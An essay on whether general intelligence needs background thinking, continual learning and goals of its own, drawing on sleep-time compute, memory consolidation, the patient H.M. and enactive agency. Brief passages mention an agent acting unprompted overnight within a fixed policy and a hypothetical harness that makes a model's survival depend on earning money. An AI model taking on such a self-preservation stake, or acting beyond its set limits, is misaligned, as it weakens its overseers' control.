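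The experimenters used 7,500 school-level word problems from a benchmark called GSM-Symbolic and 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the word problems, and o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on the competition problems. With prepared notes, the models needed about a fifth as much computation after the question to reach the same accuracy, although o1 gained little. Additional preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the word problems and 18% on the competition problems, with a similar amount of computation after the question. However, five sets of notes on a word problem generally helped more than ten.

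However, the models did slightly better on the word problems without preparation when they had the largest budgets for thinking after the question. Lin and colleagues suspect that notes written for many possible questions distract the models from the one they are asked. They found the same pattern when they scored how well a coding agent picked the files to modify for 33 additions to two open-source programs. Preparation reduced token use by up to a third at small budgets, but the unprepared agent, which corresponds to the copy that had been off in the two-copies test, did better at large ones.

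Preparation also depends on guessing roughly what is coming. Lin and colleagues measured how predictable each word problem's question was by the probability that another model, Llama2-70B, gave it after reading the context. They sorted the questions into five groups, and the advantage of preparation grew with predictability. In the most predictable case, the context described a grape field with an annual harvest, and the question was how many grapes the owner could harvest in two years. In one of the least predictable, the context gave the times for stages of a walk to a shop, and the question added a 48-minute coffee stop. The predictable questions were also simpler, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of predictability from that of simplicity. The models did much worse when they had to answer without ever seeing the question, so they were not merely guessing it in advance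 and storing the answer.

### Sorting memories between sessions

An agent that works for months can also use idle time to revise its own records. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between two models. After each session, one model writes short notes, such as where toilet paper is usually kept in a simulated house, without comparing them with earlier notes. Every few sessions, the other reads the new notes, the older ones that the agent has recently used and, where necessary, the full record of what happened. It then writes a smaller set of notes to replace the ones it read. Anything it leaves out disappears from the agent's working memory.

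The experimenters trained this second model by rewarding it when the agent did well with the new notes. They also hid some notes at random and measured how much worse the agent did, so that duplicate notes earned no reward. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the agent succeeded 41.1% of the time, 7 percentage points more than with the strongest rival memory system, while using a twelfth of the memory. The method also beat its rivals on household tasks (60.2%) and website tasks (52.3%), neither of which was used in its training. The agent's own weights did not change. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a more radical design, in which a model stops taking input and uses data it generated itself to move recent memories into more stable weights.

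Companies now sell a version of this. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a feature called "dreaming" at a developer conference (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The scheduled process reviews an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, then reorganises the agent's memory. Developers can require human approval of the changes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by one customer, the legal software company Harvey. Without details of those tests, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from dreaming.

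Consolidating memory can shrink an agent's store without making its answers more accurate. Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, tested a design with a "sleep" phase that removes duplicates. On a record of 13,000 software issues, it cut the store by 58% while keeping mostly the right entries. On questions about 475 sessions of personal chat, it scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for simply searching the raw records. That difference was within the margin of error, so the benefit there was a smaller store. Consolidation also requires predicting what will matter later. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, along with guaranteeing that safety-critical records survive. Summer Yue's lost instruction would be such a record.

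None of these systems has to run continuously. They consolidate every few sessions or on a schedule, and a harness could instead consolidate at the start of the next session if the user were willing to wait.

### When background work pays

Whether preparation is worth its cost is a matter of simple accounting. Suppose *n* questions will come, each costing *c* to answer from scratch. Background work costs *B* and anticipates a share *p* of the questions, and each anticipated question then costs *s* less. Without preparation the total is *nc*. With it, the total is

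*B* + *np*(*c* − *s*) + *n*(1 − *p*)*c* = *B* + *nc* − *nps*

so preparation pays when *nps* > *B*: the number of questions, times the share anticipated, times the saving per question, must exceed the cost of the work.

Suppose preparation takes 20,000 tokens, an unprepared answer 5,000 and a prepared answer 1,000, the fivefold saving that Lin and colleagues found. Then *s* is 4,000. The system breaks even at 10 questions if it anticipates half of them, and at 50 if it anticipates a tenth. Idle computation may also be cheaper, because nobody is waiting for it. Lin and colleagues assumed that a token costs ten times as much at question time, which lowers the break-even points to 1 and 5 questions. In their test with several questions about each context, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower with ten questions than with one.

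The formula assumes that wrong guesses during preparation do no harm. If irrelevant notes add *d* tokens to the work of answering each unanticipated question, the condition becomes *n*[*ps* − (1 − *p*)*d*] > *B*. If a tenth of the questions are anticipated and *d* is 500, the bracket is 400 − 450 = −50, so preparation uses more tokens than it saves, however many questions come. *IdleSpec* (2026) describes a way to limit this harm. An agent drafts several possible next steps while it waits for the result of its last action. The model then receives the drafts along with the result and can ignore them.

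*Principles and applications of continual computation* (Horvitz, 2001) works out how a system should divide its idle time. To minimize the expected wait for the next answer, the system should work on the most probable problem until it is solved, then on the next most probable, regardless of how long each takes. This is because each minute of preparation shortens the expected wait by one minute multiplied by the probability that the problem will come up. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a 10-minute problem, a 20% chance of a 60-minute problem, and a 30% chance of something unforeseen that takes 20 minutes. The expected wait is 5 + 12 + 6 = 23 minutes. Ten idle minutes save 5 minutes on average if spent on the short problem, but only 2 if spent on the long one. If each minute of delay on the long problem were three times as harmful, the system should work on that problem first, because 0.2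 × 3 is more than 0.5.

In this example, the expected wait is 6 minutes even with unlimited idle time. Horvitz points out that a system can allow for unforeseen problems in its estimates but cannot start solving a problem it has not specified.

### When there is no time to think

A deadline can make preparation worthwhile for even a single question. Suppose each answer is worth $1 if it arrives within 30 seconds and nothing afterwards, and the model writes 50 tokens a second. An unprepared answer takes 100 seconds and a prepared one takes 20, so only the prepared answer is worth anything. At $10 per million tokens, the preparation costs $0.20 and each prepared answer costs $0.01. If there are *n* questions and the system has probability *p* of anticipating each one, the expected net gain is *np* × $0.99 − $0.20. A single question therefore justifies the preparation if the system has a better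 than 20% chance of anticipating it. Without the deadline, and with a 50% chance of anticipating each question, the same preparation would need ten questions to break even.

Cutting a model's reasoning short is a poor substitute for letting it plan in the background. When Wen and colleagues stopped a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, at its token limit in their real-time games, it scored 0.01, because the interrupted reasoning usually produced no usable move. A model that doesn't reason at length scored 0.39. Horvitz distinguishes methods that have a usable partial answer at any moment from methods that are worthless until they finish, and long chains of reasoning can evidently be the second kind.

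Faster chips help, but running more chips in parallel does not always help, because some problems need many steps in sequence. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) tests background work on such a problem. The model keeps recent text word for word and compresses older text into a store of fixed size. Before deleting the recent text, the model rereads it one or more times and updates the store, without taking in new input or producing words. It must then answer in a single pass. This background processing is a small counterexample to the claim in *Retiring “AGI”* that language models can think only by producing tokens.

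The task was to apply Rule 110, which repeatedly rewrites a row of zeros and ones and has no known general shortcut. Asked about rows after 32 rewrites, the model was right about 10% of the time after one pass over the text, about 20% after two, and more than 30% after three or four. On long arithmetic word problems that needed six operations, using four passes instead of one raised the accuracy of a model called Ouro from 41.9% to 61.5%. In the word problems, however, the question came before the text, so the model knew what to prepare for. A third task avoided this by giving the model a starting point only after it had read a scattered set of links. The model then had to follow up to 16 links from that point, and extra passes helped most with the longer chains.

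In all these tests, Lee and colleagues did not let the model think further once it received a question. They therefore showed that earlier work helps when later work is impossible, but not that a model would have failed if it still had the text. The earlier work also need not be recent. Training is a form of preparation, so a model can meet a deadline by answering at once from what it learned a year ago, without having computed anything since.

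### What brains do at rest

Brains keep working between tasks. A network of brain regions is more active when people rest than during many tasks that require attention to the outside world. The hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, replays recent experiences during rest and sleep, and neuroscientists think this helps move memories into longer-term storage in the cortex. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Momennejad and colleagues in which signs of replay during rest predicted how much people's planning improved. They also note that a sleeping animal cannot respond to danger, so sleep presumably has benefits that outweigh this risk.

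This is good evidence that offline processing is useful to brains, although a correlation between replay and better planning doesn't by itself prove that one causes the other. The evidence doesn't show that every mind needs such processing. A computer can keep an exact record of its day and, if nothing is urgent, process it when somebody asks, whereas an animal can't keep such a record or stop for an hour to review it when a predator appears. Ye and colleagues borrow the division between fast and slow memory from a theory of the brain, but treat it as a design principle rather than a biological claim about language models. Sleep also fits poorly with the view that general intelligence involves uninterrupted operation, because an animal stops dealing with the world while it sleeps.

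### Whether thinking on demand is enough

The main objection to requiring background planning is that a system that has kept the context can always do the same work later. It can wait for the question, run the whole preparation then, and answer from the resulting notes. With the same random choices, it will write the same notes and give the same answer. It can also do better, because it now knows the question and can ignore everything irrelevant to it. The results at large compute budgets in *Sleep-time Compute* fit this argument well.

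Some jobs have deadlines that make background planning necessary. If an agent must react within a second to a situation that takes an hour of sequential thought, it can succeed only by doing the thinking beforehand. But this requirement comes from the job and the speed of the hardware rather than from general intelligence. People think at different speeds, and we would still call someone generally intelligent if they needed until tomorrow to answer a hard question.

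A defender of background planning can also point to problems that nobody thought to ask about. Suppose a supplier writes in March that a contract will renew unless the customer cancels by June, and an email in May mentions that the only department using the service is closing. The owner of the inbox never connects the two messages, and so never asks about the contract. Giving an AI system more computation to answer questions cannot help in this case.

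This reply is stronger because some computation has to happen without a request, but that computation doesn't have to be continuous. The email in May is an input, and a harness could call the model to check each new message against what it has stored. If the model missed a connection then, a nightly review started by a timer could still find it. In both cases, a system that is off most of the time could catch the problem before June.

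There is also little evidence yet on how well machines do this. For ProAct, the assistant that prepares during idle time, Hu and colleagues built a test of 200 scenarios based on predictable chains of needs. Success on this test shows that an agent can prepare for what usually comes next. The contract is harder because the system has to notice that there is a problem before it can start planning. That depends on whether it can find problems on its own, not on how many hours it runs.

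## Whether learning must continue during operation

An AI assistant can use its records well, for example by connecting a March contract with a May email, without getting better at its job. Human assistants usually improve. After six months with the same inbox, they know which senders matter, what the owner means by "soon" and how to turn somebody down politely. Some researchers think that a system that can't improve in this way falls short of general intelligence. Others reply that today's models already improve while in use, without changing their weights.

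### Three ways to learn after deployment

The quickest way for a model to learn during operation is within its context window. If the owner rewrites three draft replies, the fourth draft will probably be closer to what the owner wants, because the model reads the corrections along with the new email. The model can read the corrections in full until they leave the window, and then it loses them. How long they stay depends on the work. An assistant that processes 10,000 tokens an hour would fill a million-token window in 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

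A harness can preserve the lesson by storing a note, such as "keep refusals under three sentences". Notes can last for years, the owner can read and correct them, and a different model can use them. But they contain only what somebody noticed and could put into words, and they have no effect unless the harness loads them at the right moment.

Finally, a developer can fine-tune the model's weights on the owner's corrections. The lesson then takes up no room in the context, and it can include things that are hard to describe, such as a tone of voice. But training usually takes many examples, and nobody can easily see what the model has learned or remove a single item. Training also changes only one model's weights. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, asks what would happen to learning on the job when the model "resets every two months".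 Notes would carry over to the new model, but the training would have to be repeated.

| | Context window | Stored notes | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives the end of a session | No | Yes | Yes |
| Survives a change of model | No | Yes | No, unless someone repeats the training |
| Keeps exact details | Yes | If someone wrote them down | Unreliably |
| Keeps skills that are hard to describe | Partly, through examples | Poorly | Yes |
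| Typical failure | The window fills up | The harness doesn't retrieve the note | The model forgets older abilities |

The last entry refers to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on something new abruptly loses abilities it had before. This happens because the same weights serve many purposes, and the new examples contain no information about the old ones.

Training a network on a new example can make it get an old one wrong, even if the network has only two weights. Suppose a network multiplies its two inputs by *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. It has learned to answer 2 to the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. A developer now trains it to answer 3 to the input (1, 0). Since the second input is zero, training changes only *w*₁, which rises from 1 to 3. The network now answers the new input correctly, but it answers 4 to the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have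 given both correct answers, but training didn't find them because the old example was missing.

One remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which in this case leads to the right weights. Another, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, though a strong penalty also makes new things harder to learn. A system that learns only from its context and notes avoids the problem because its weights don't change.

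### Why experience might be necessary

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that current systems don't really learn for themselves. Engineers run the learning from outside by collecting the data, choosing the objectives, ordering the training stages and checking the results. Once deployed, a model learns "essentially *nothing*", and if its surroundings change, people have to build a new version. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, makes the same criticism of prompts and retrieved notes, because someone still has to choose the prompt and what to retrieve.

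Dupoux and colleagues compare this with a toddler who gets a new toy. The child may try things at random, watch another child, follow a parent's instructions, or stop and imagine what the toy could do, and nobody schedules when the child switches between these. They argue that a machine that could do the same would cope better with the real world, because real situations keep changing and include endless rare cases, which no fixed set of training data can cover.

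Their proposed architecture has three parts:

- System A learns by observation. It builds a predictive model of what it sees and hears, much as infants become attuned to the sounds of their native language before they can speak it.
- System B learns by action. It tries things, observes the results and adjusts its behaviour to reach a goal, as a child does when learning to walk.
- System M decides which kind of learning to do. It monitors signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty, and connects or disconnects the other two systems and a memory of past episodes.

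Systems A and B make up for each other's weaknesses. System A, which learns by observation, can't easily separate causes from correlations on its own, and System B, which learns by trial and error, needs a huge number of trials on its own. System A's predictive model lets System B plan instead of trying everything, and System B's actions give System A more informative data. In a robot, System M might respond to a run of surprising results by switching from routine behaviour to exploration. Later it could shut off the sensors and motors and replay the day's events for further learning, as animals seem to do in sleep.

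Dupoux and colleagues describe this design as a blueprint and report no test of a complete system. It gives only limited support to the idea that learning must be uninterrupted, because the robot does some of its learning offline. System M is also fixed during the robot's life, since its rules would come from a simulated process of evolution. A frozen model that manages its own notes has the same general form, in which a fixed part governs the parts that change. The important difference is how much the notes can hold compared with weights, and how well the model can use them.

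In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human-made data is running out as a source of improvement and can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They conclude that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Each agent would have a stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of short exchanges from which little carries over. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep and exercise for many months, see which of its recommendations worked, and accept a short-term setback to reach a long-term goal.

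Silver and Sutton's argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The claim about discovery requires that someone collect experience, but not that the deployed system learn from it. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Most of that learning took place before it received any competition problem. But Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that AlphaProof also kept training during the competition, on variations of the problems it was trying to solve, so it is also an example of a system that changed its weights during operation.

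The claim about the health assistant requires something to carry over after deployment. But Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that adaptation may happen by any means, including within a context. By that standard, a frozen model with good enough notes might qualify. Dupoux and colleagues set a higher standard, and this difference explains much of the apparent disagreement about whether models "learn".

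### Tracking in a world that never changes

A system must presumably keep learning if its world keeps changing. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) argues that continued learning can help even if the world stays the same. The paper distinguishes converging, which means settling on the best single solution, from tracking, which means continually adjusting to the current situation. An agent with too little memory to represent every situation at once may do better by fitting the part of the world it is in now and forgetting the rest.

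Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, describes their simplest experiment in detail. An agent wanders at random among twenty squares, ten black squares in a row followed by ten white. At each step it either moves to a neighbouring square or looks at the colour of the one it is on. It has to predict the probability *y* that a look will show black, and its whole memory is a single number *w*:

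*y* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*))

After each look, the agent changes *w* by α(*s* − *y*), where *s* is 1 for black and 0 for white, and the step size α controls how strongly it reacts. With a tiny step size, *w* settles near 0 and the agent always predicts 50%, which is the best fixed prediction because half the squares are black. With α = 4, an agent that starts at 50% raises its prediction to 88% after seeing black once, and to 92% after seeing black again. If it then wanders into the white region, its prediction drops to 23% after one look.

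Koop scored the predictions with a loss that is zero for a perfect prediction and 0.69 for a constant 50%. The best tracking agent had a loss of 0.10 when it looked on 80% of steps, 0.24 when it looked on half, and 0.45 when it looked on a fifth. Very large step sizes did worse than not tracking, because the agent's predictions became so confident that it took many looks to reverse them. The squares never changed colour, so the whole gain from tracking came from the agent's own movement.

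The result is sound, but it doesn't show that weights must change. Suppose a different agent never learns and only remembers the last colour it saw. If the squares form a ring, two successive looks in the 80% case show different colours about 2% of the time. A fixed rule that gives a 98% probability to the last colour would therefore have an average loss of 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 3.91, or about 0.10, which equals the tracking agent's best result. The same calculation gives 0.22 and 0.39 when looks are rarer, slightly better than tracking. The agent needed one piece of retained state, whether an engineer calls it a weight or a note.

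The team's experiments with the board game Go, on a five-by-five board, are harder to dismiss. One program learned from 250,000 games against itself and then stopped learning. The tracking program started each game with nothing learned and played 10,000 practice games from the current position before every move. It won 62.5% to 86.5% of the games, depending on how detailed the programs' description of the board was, and used less than half as much computing time. The program that had stopped learning would play in the centre because that is usually good, even when a corner move would win the game.

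However, the tracking program discarded everything it had learned when the game ended, so it gained no lasting skill. This was closer to planning at the time of a decision than to learning on the job. Koop also reports a test by David Silver that combined the two approaches. Against an established Go program at its weakest setting, long-term knowledge alone won 5% of games, short-term adaptation alone won 18%, and the combination won 32%. A language model similarly combines long-term knowledge in its weights with short-term adaptation in its context.

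*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which Sutton helped write, makes continual learning a general principle. Its agents have no special training period, and learn more slowly about parts of the world that seem stable so that they can learn faster about parts that start to change. The plan describes treating all moments alike as partly a discipline the researchers impose on themselves, so it is a choice about how to do research rather than a finding about what intelligence requires.

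### Facts go out of date, and skills are hard to write down

A frozen store of facts becomes less accurate as the world changes. If each fact has a 1% chance per day of going out of date, the share still right after *t* days is 0.99 to the power *t*. Half the facts are wrong after 69 days, and about 16% are still right after 180. A 1% daily rate is far too high for the capitals of countries, but it may be realistic for prices, deadlines, or who is handling which order. At 0.1% per day, 84% would still be right after 180 days.

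Retraining is a slow way to correct such facts. If a developer updated the whole store every 30 days, 74% of it would be right just before each update and 87% on average. A harness can do better by correcting the note about a fact when it receives new information. If it corrects nine out of ten changes on the day they happen, only one fact in a thousand becomes wrong and stays uncorrected each day, so at least 84% would be right after 180 days with no change to the weights. But the harness has to detect the change, and the model has to use the note even when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

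Skills are harder to teach through written instructions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (June 2025). He asks the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has also never played. However good the instructions became, no student would learn to play from them. Patel thinks people who try to improve a model by rewriting its prompt are in the same position as this teacher.

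The comparison is a little unfair to models. Each new student in the story is a beginner, but a language model has already read and practised an enormous amount. A professional saxophonist joining an unfamiliar band could make good use of a page of notes about how it likes to play. Some skills can also be written down exactly. An agent that learns to extract figures from a supplier's invoices can save the procedure as a program and run it next time without relearning it. Notes work well when they only have to direct abilities the model already has, but badly when the ability is missing or nobody can explain what has improved.

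Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and writing essays with him. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and became good once it had seen how he rewrote them. But the model lost this understanding when the session ended, and summaries didn't reliably preserve it either. Claude Code, a coding agent, sometimes undid an optimisation he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for the change.

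### Whether missing learning delays AGI

These experiences led Patel to expect that AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment if progress stopped in 2025. He wrote that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and that he saw no obvious way to add this ability to current models. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected very rapid change after that, because thousands of copies could learn different jobs and pool what they had learned.

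Some readers disagreed in replies to the essay. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but saw these as differences of degree. He also thought that simple fine-tuning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that in most useful work, something other than the lack of on-the-job learning was holding models back. Another reader, who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, expected AI systems to speed up AI research first and then solve continual learning sooner than Patel thought. In that forecast, developers add a training run on real work every week at first, and later every day.

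In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that developers' spending was evidence that models lacked the ability to learn during operation, because paying heavily to train particular skills into models in advance would make little sense if a model that learned like a person were close.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed when Patel interviewed him in 2026. As Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it, Amodei thinks that learning within a context falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning, and that the difference from human learning probably doesn't matter. Research mathematics gives this view strong support. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Unless Anthropic made an exception and updated Claude's weights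 during the work, the system had to keep everything it discovered in its contexts and files. Evidently, a system can do some of the hardest intellectual work without retraining itself.

Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a proof is text, a computer can check each step, and the model can record its reasons in the notes. An editor's sense of what an audience enjoys can't be written down or checked in this way. The proof shows that frozen models can make major discoveries, but they may still make poor long-term colleagues.

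Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. One reason is how fast AI has improved in fields where a computer can check the answer, and what this implies for AI research. Another is evidence that AI already speeds up its own development, including an assessment that the research organisation METR made after three months inside Anthropic.

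In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities, and that it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. But he has changed his mind about how much this matters for the date. If AI can do AI research without learning on the job like a person, then lacking that ability may delay the automation of office work for a while without delaying the research that could give models the ability. This is close to what the *AI 2027* forecaster had told him a year earlier.

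### Updating weights in use

Researchers have made some progress towards models that change their weights after deployment. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model write its own training material. Given a passage, the model lists facts and implications that follow from it, and a short training run on that list changes the model's weights. The researchers then ask it questions about the passage without showing the passage again. They reward the model for writing material that leads to better answers, so it gradually learns to write more useful training material.

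Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before it had seen the passages. Training on the passages alone raised the score to only 33.5%, while training on material it generated itself raised it to 47.0%. That was slightly better than the 46.3% it reached with material from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But when it learned one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse, so the method doesn't prevent catastrophic forgetting.

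*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, by Jessy Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), describes a way to reduce forgetting. Their model contains a large table of memory slots and reads only a few of them for each token. When it learns something new, training changes only the slots that the new text uses much more than ordinary text does. The researchers taught the model new facts and then tested it on unrelated general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights, by 71% with a popular method that needs less computing power, and by 11% with the sparse method, which taught the model just as many of the new facts.

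An 11% loss would still be serious if it happened every week. Both experiments tested knowledge of facts, which notes can already store fairly well, so neither shows that a model can acquire the kind of skill Patel's editors have. Both methods train the model in separate runs, so neither requires the system to run all the time.

### The patient H.M.

The case of Henry Molaison, known during his lifetime as H.M., comes close to testing whether a mind needs to keep learning. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison had fewer seizures but could form almost no new conscious memories. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that in April 1955 he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27.

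The operation did not lower his IQ, which was 104 beforehand and 112 in 1955, but he scored only 67 on a memory scale with an average of 100. He could hold a conversation, follow a joke and reason about a problem in front of him. He could also keep something in mind for as long as he attended to it. He once remembered the number 584 for a quarter of an hour by working out sums that led back to it. About a minute after he turned to something else, he had forgotten both the number and the sums.

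Hardly anyone would conclude that Molaison had stopped being generally intelligent. This counts strongly against a definition of general intelligence that requires a mind to keep adding to its conscious knowledge. But he had learned normally for 27 years before the operation, so his case doesn't show that a mind could be intelligent without ever learning. Learning may be necessary to become intelligent but not to remain so. The comparison with a trained model holds quite well here, since the model has also done its learning beforehand.

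In another respect, Molaison was almost the opposite of a frozen model with notes, because he could still acquire skills but couldn't remember events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days and kept the improvement from one day to the next, though each day he thought he had never done it before. A model with good notes can look up what happened last week, but practice doesn't make it more skilful. Molaison could also retain some new knowledge. *What's new with the amnesic patient H.M.?* (Corkin, 2002) reports that he could draw the floor plan of a house he had moved to after the operation.

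Intelligence tests are also poorly suited to showing what he had lost, because their questions take only seconds or minutes, a span he could still manage. The same is true of most tests for AI models, including ARC-AGI-3, whose unfamiliar games require learning, but only within a game. A measure that counts long-term memory separately, such as the AGI score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, would have rated him much lower.

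Molaison's memory loss was clear in his daily life. He lived with his parents, later with a relative, and from 1980 until his death in 2008 in a nursing home. For a time he did simple assembly work at a rehabilitation centre, such as mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays. Milner, Corkin and Teuber found in 1968 that he couldn't describe the place, the job or the route he travelled every day. He had the intelligence for far more demanding work, but he needed other people to supply what he couldn't remember. A harness can do part of this for a model by loading the right notes at the start of each session, so the model doesn't have to remember they exist. It can't yet give the model the practised judgement a colleague acquires in six months.

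## Whether general intelligence needs goals and initiative of its own

A colleague with six months' experience usually also has ideas about what to do next. An AI assistant could have the same practised judgement and still do nothing until its owner wrote to it. Whether this would count against its general intelligence depends on what exactly it lacks, because people who say that a machine has no goals or initiative of its own may have any of four abilities in mind. Suppose the owner of an inbox is planning a trip to Lisbon:

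- Choosing sub-goals. The owner asks the assistant to book the trip, and it decides to check first whether the owner's passport is still valid.
- Inferring a goal nobody stated. The owner forwards a wedding invitation for the same week without comment, and the assistant works out that the trip has to move.
- Starting without a call. The airline cancels the flight at 3 a.m., and the assistant begins rebooking while the owner sleeps.
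- Originating a final goal. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The assistant would have one if it took up the history of Lisbon's trams out of interest, though nobody needed to know about them.

Today's agents regularly choose sub-goals, but Chai and Railton (2025) note in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still set most of the end goals, as a passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination. Testers can measure how well an agent infers unstated goals, for example with games that come without instructions.

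Developers can easily make an agent start work unprompted, using a timer or a similar trigger. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that begins work when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. In one overnight session, it chose its own maintenance tasks. But its routines for inspection and self-improvement were built in, and a policy written beforehand ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes. So although the agent acted without being asked, it served goals its designers had chosen. Most of the philosophical dispute is about final goals.

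### A mathematician who only answers questions

Suppose a mathematician works only on questions that other people bring her and doesn't care which theorems anyone proves. Once she has a question, she decides which special cases to try, invents definitions, and gives up on approaches that lead nowhere. If the question is badly worded, she works out what the person meant. So she chooses sub-goals and infers unstated goals as well as anybody, but in mathematics she has no final goals and never starts work on her own initiative.

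If a mathematician proved theorems only when asked, her colleagues might find her strangely incurious, but they would have no reason to call her less intelligent than a mathematician who proved the same theorems unprompted.

Finding good questions is arguably a large part of mathematical talent, but a mathematician who doesn't pursue questions on her own initiative could still have that talent. If asked which problem in number theory most deserves attention, she might give an excellent answer, with reasons, and lack only the wish to work on it. If she couldn't tell a deep question from a dull one even when asked, she would have a real gap in her ability, which a tester could detect by asking her such questions.

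A real person like this would still have many final goals outside mathematics, such as staying alive and being liked, and was probably a curious child. So her case can't prove that a mind with no final goals could be intelligent. It does suggest that we judge people's intelligence by what they can do, regardless of who chose the question, and anyone who wants to judge machines differently needs to argue for it.

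### An argument for the requirement

Such an argument might run as follows:

1. General intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environment.
2. Only an agent can achieve goals. Anything else is an instrument with which somebody achieves theirs.
3. An agent, properly speaking, acts on goals of its own.
4. A system that starts only when called, and pursues only the goals people give it, has no goals of its own.
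5. Such a system is therefore not generally intelligent.

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) collects several well-known definitions that are close to the first step. That step does not specify whose goals the system achieves. A chess program that beats everyone is very good at achieving a goal its programmers chose.

The argument has a gap between steps 2 and 3 because the word "agent" changes meaning. In step 2, an agent is anything that selects actions that lead to a goal, such as an assistant that books a trip. Step 3 requires more than this, and the first two steps don't support the added requirement. Some researchers close the gap by including the requirement in their definition of general intelligence. Calderonio quotes Roli and colleagues (2022), who hold that a truly general AI must identify and refine its goals without human intervention. Others try to derive the requirement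 from what agency is in living things.

### Bacteria and language models

The enactive approach in philosophy and cognitive science explains minds through the activity by which living things keep themselves going. Working in this tradition, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, use three conditions for autonomous agency:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and by doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
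- Normativity: because the system can fail to sustain itself, some things are good or bad for it, and its goals come from this.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of what it does, and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings according to those goals.

Their standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism makes the membrane and chemicals it consists of, which is why sugar is good for it and some other substances are poisonous. By swimming, it changes which of these substances it meets. When a nurse moves a hospital patient into a better position, the patient also benefits, but the movement isn't the patient's action.

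Language models do badly by this standard. People build and maintain them, engineers set their training objectives, and nothing is at stake for the model if an answer is wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict about the third condition because a model reads its own output as it writes and a harness can extend this loop, which lets the system partly steer itself. They conclude that a model is an "interlocutor automaton", a kind of library that talks, which can greatly change how people act but has no agency of its own.

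This may be a good account of agency, but it isn't yet an account of general intelligence, since the bacterium meets all three conditions and can't do arithmetic. Connecting agency to intelligence requires a historical claim, and Barandiaran and Almendros add that minds arose in nature through the evolution of agency, not through playing chess. Sekatskaya accepts this history but denies that it settles whether intelligence requires agency. Animals had to find food and avoid predators long before any of them could think about complicated things, so in animals reasoning always comes with the ability to start an action. Engineers gave language models reasoning first, and the models reason well while remaining passive. Sekatskaya takes this to prove that the connection between reasoning and initiative is an accident of evolution.

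An engineer could try to give an existing model something at stake by putting it in a harness that must earn money to pay for its own servers and shuts down permanently if it fails. Barandiaran and Almendros would probably say that the engineer has only imposed a norm from outside. But even if this arrangement did create real goals, the model would solve the same equations as before.

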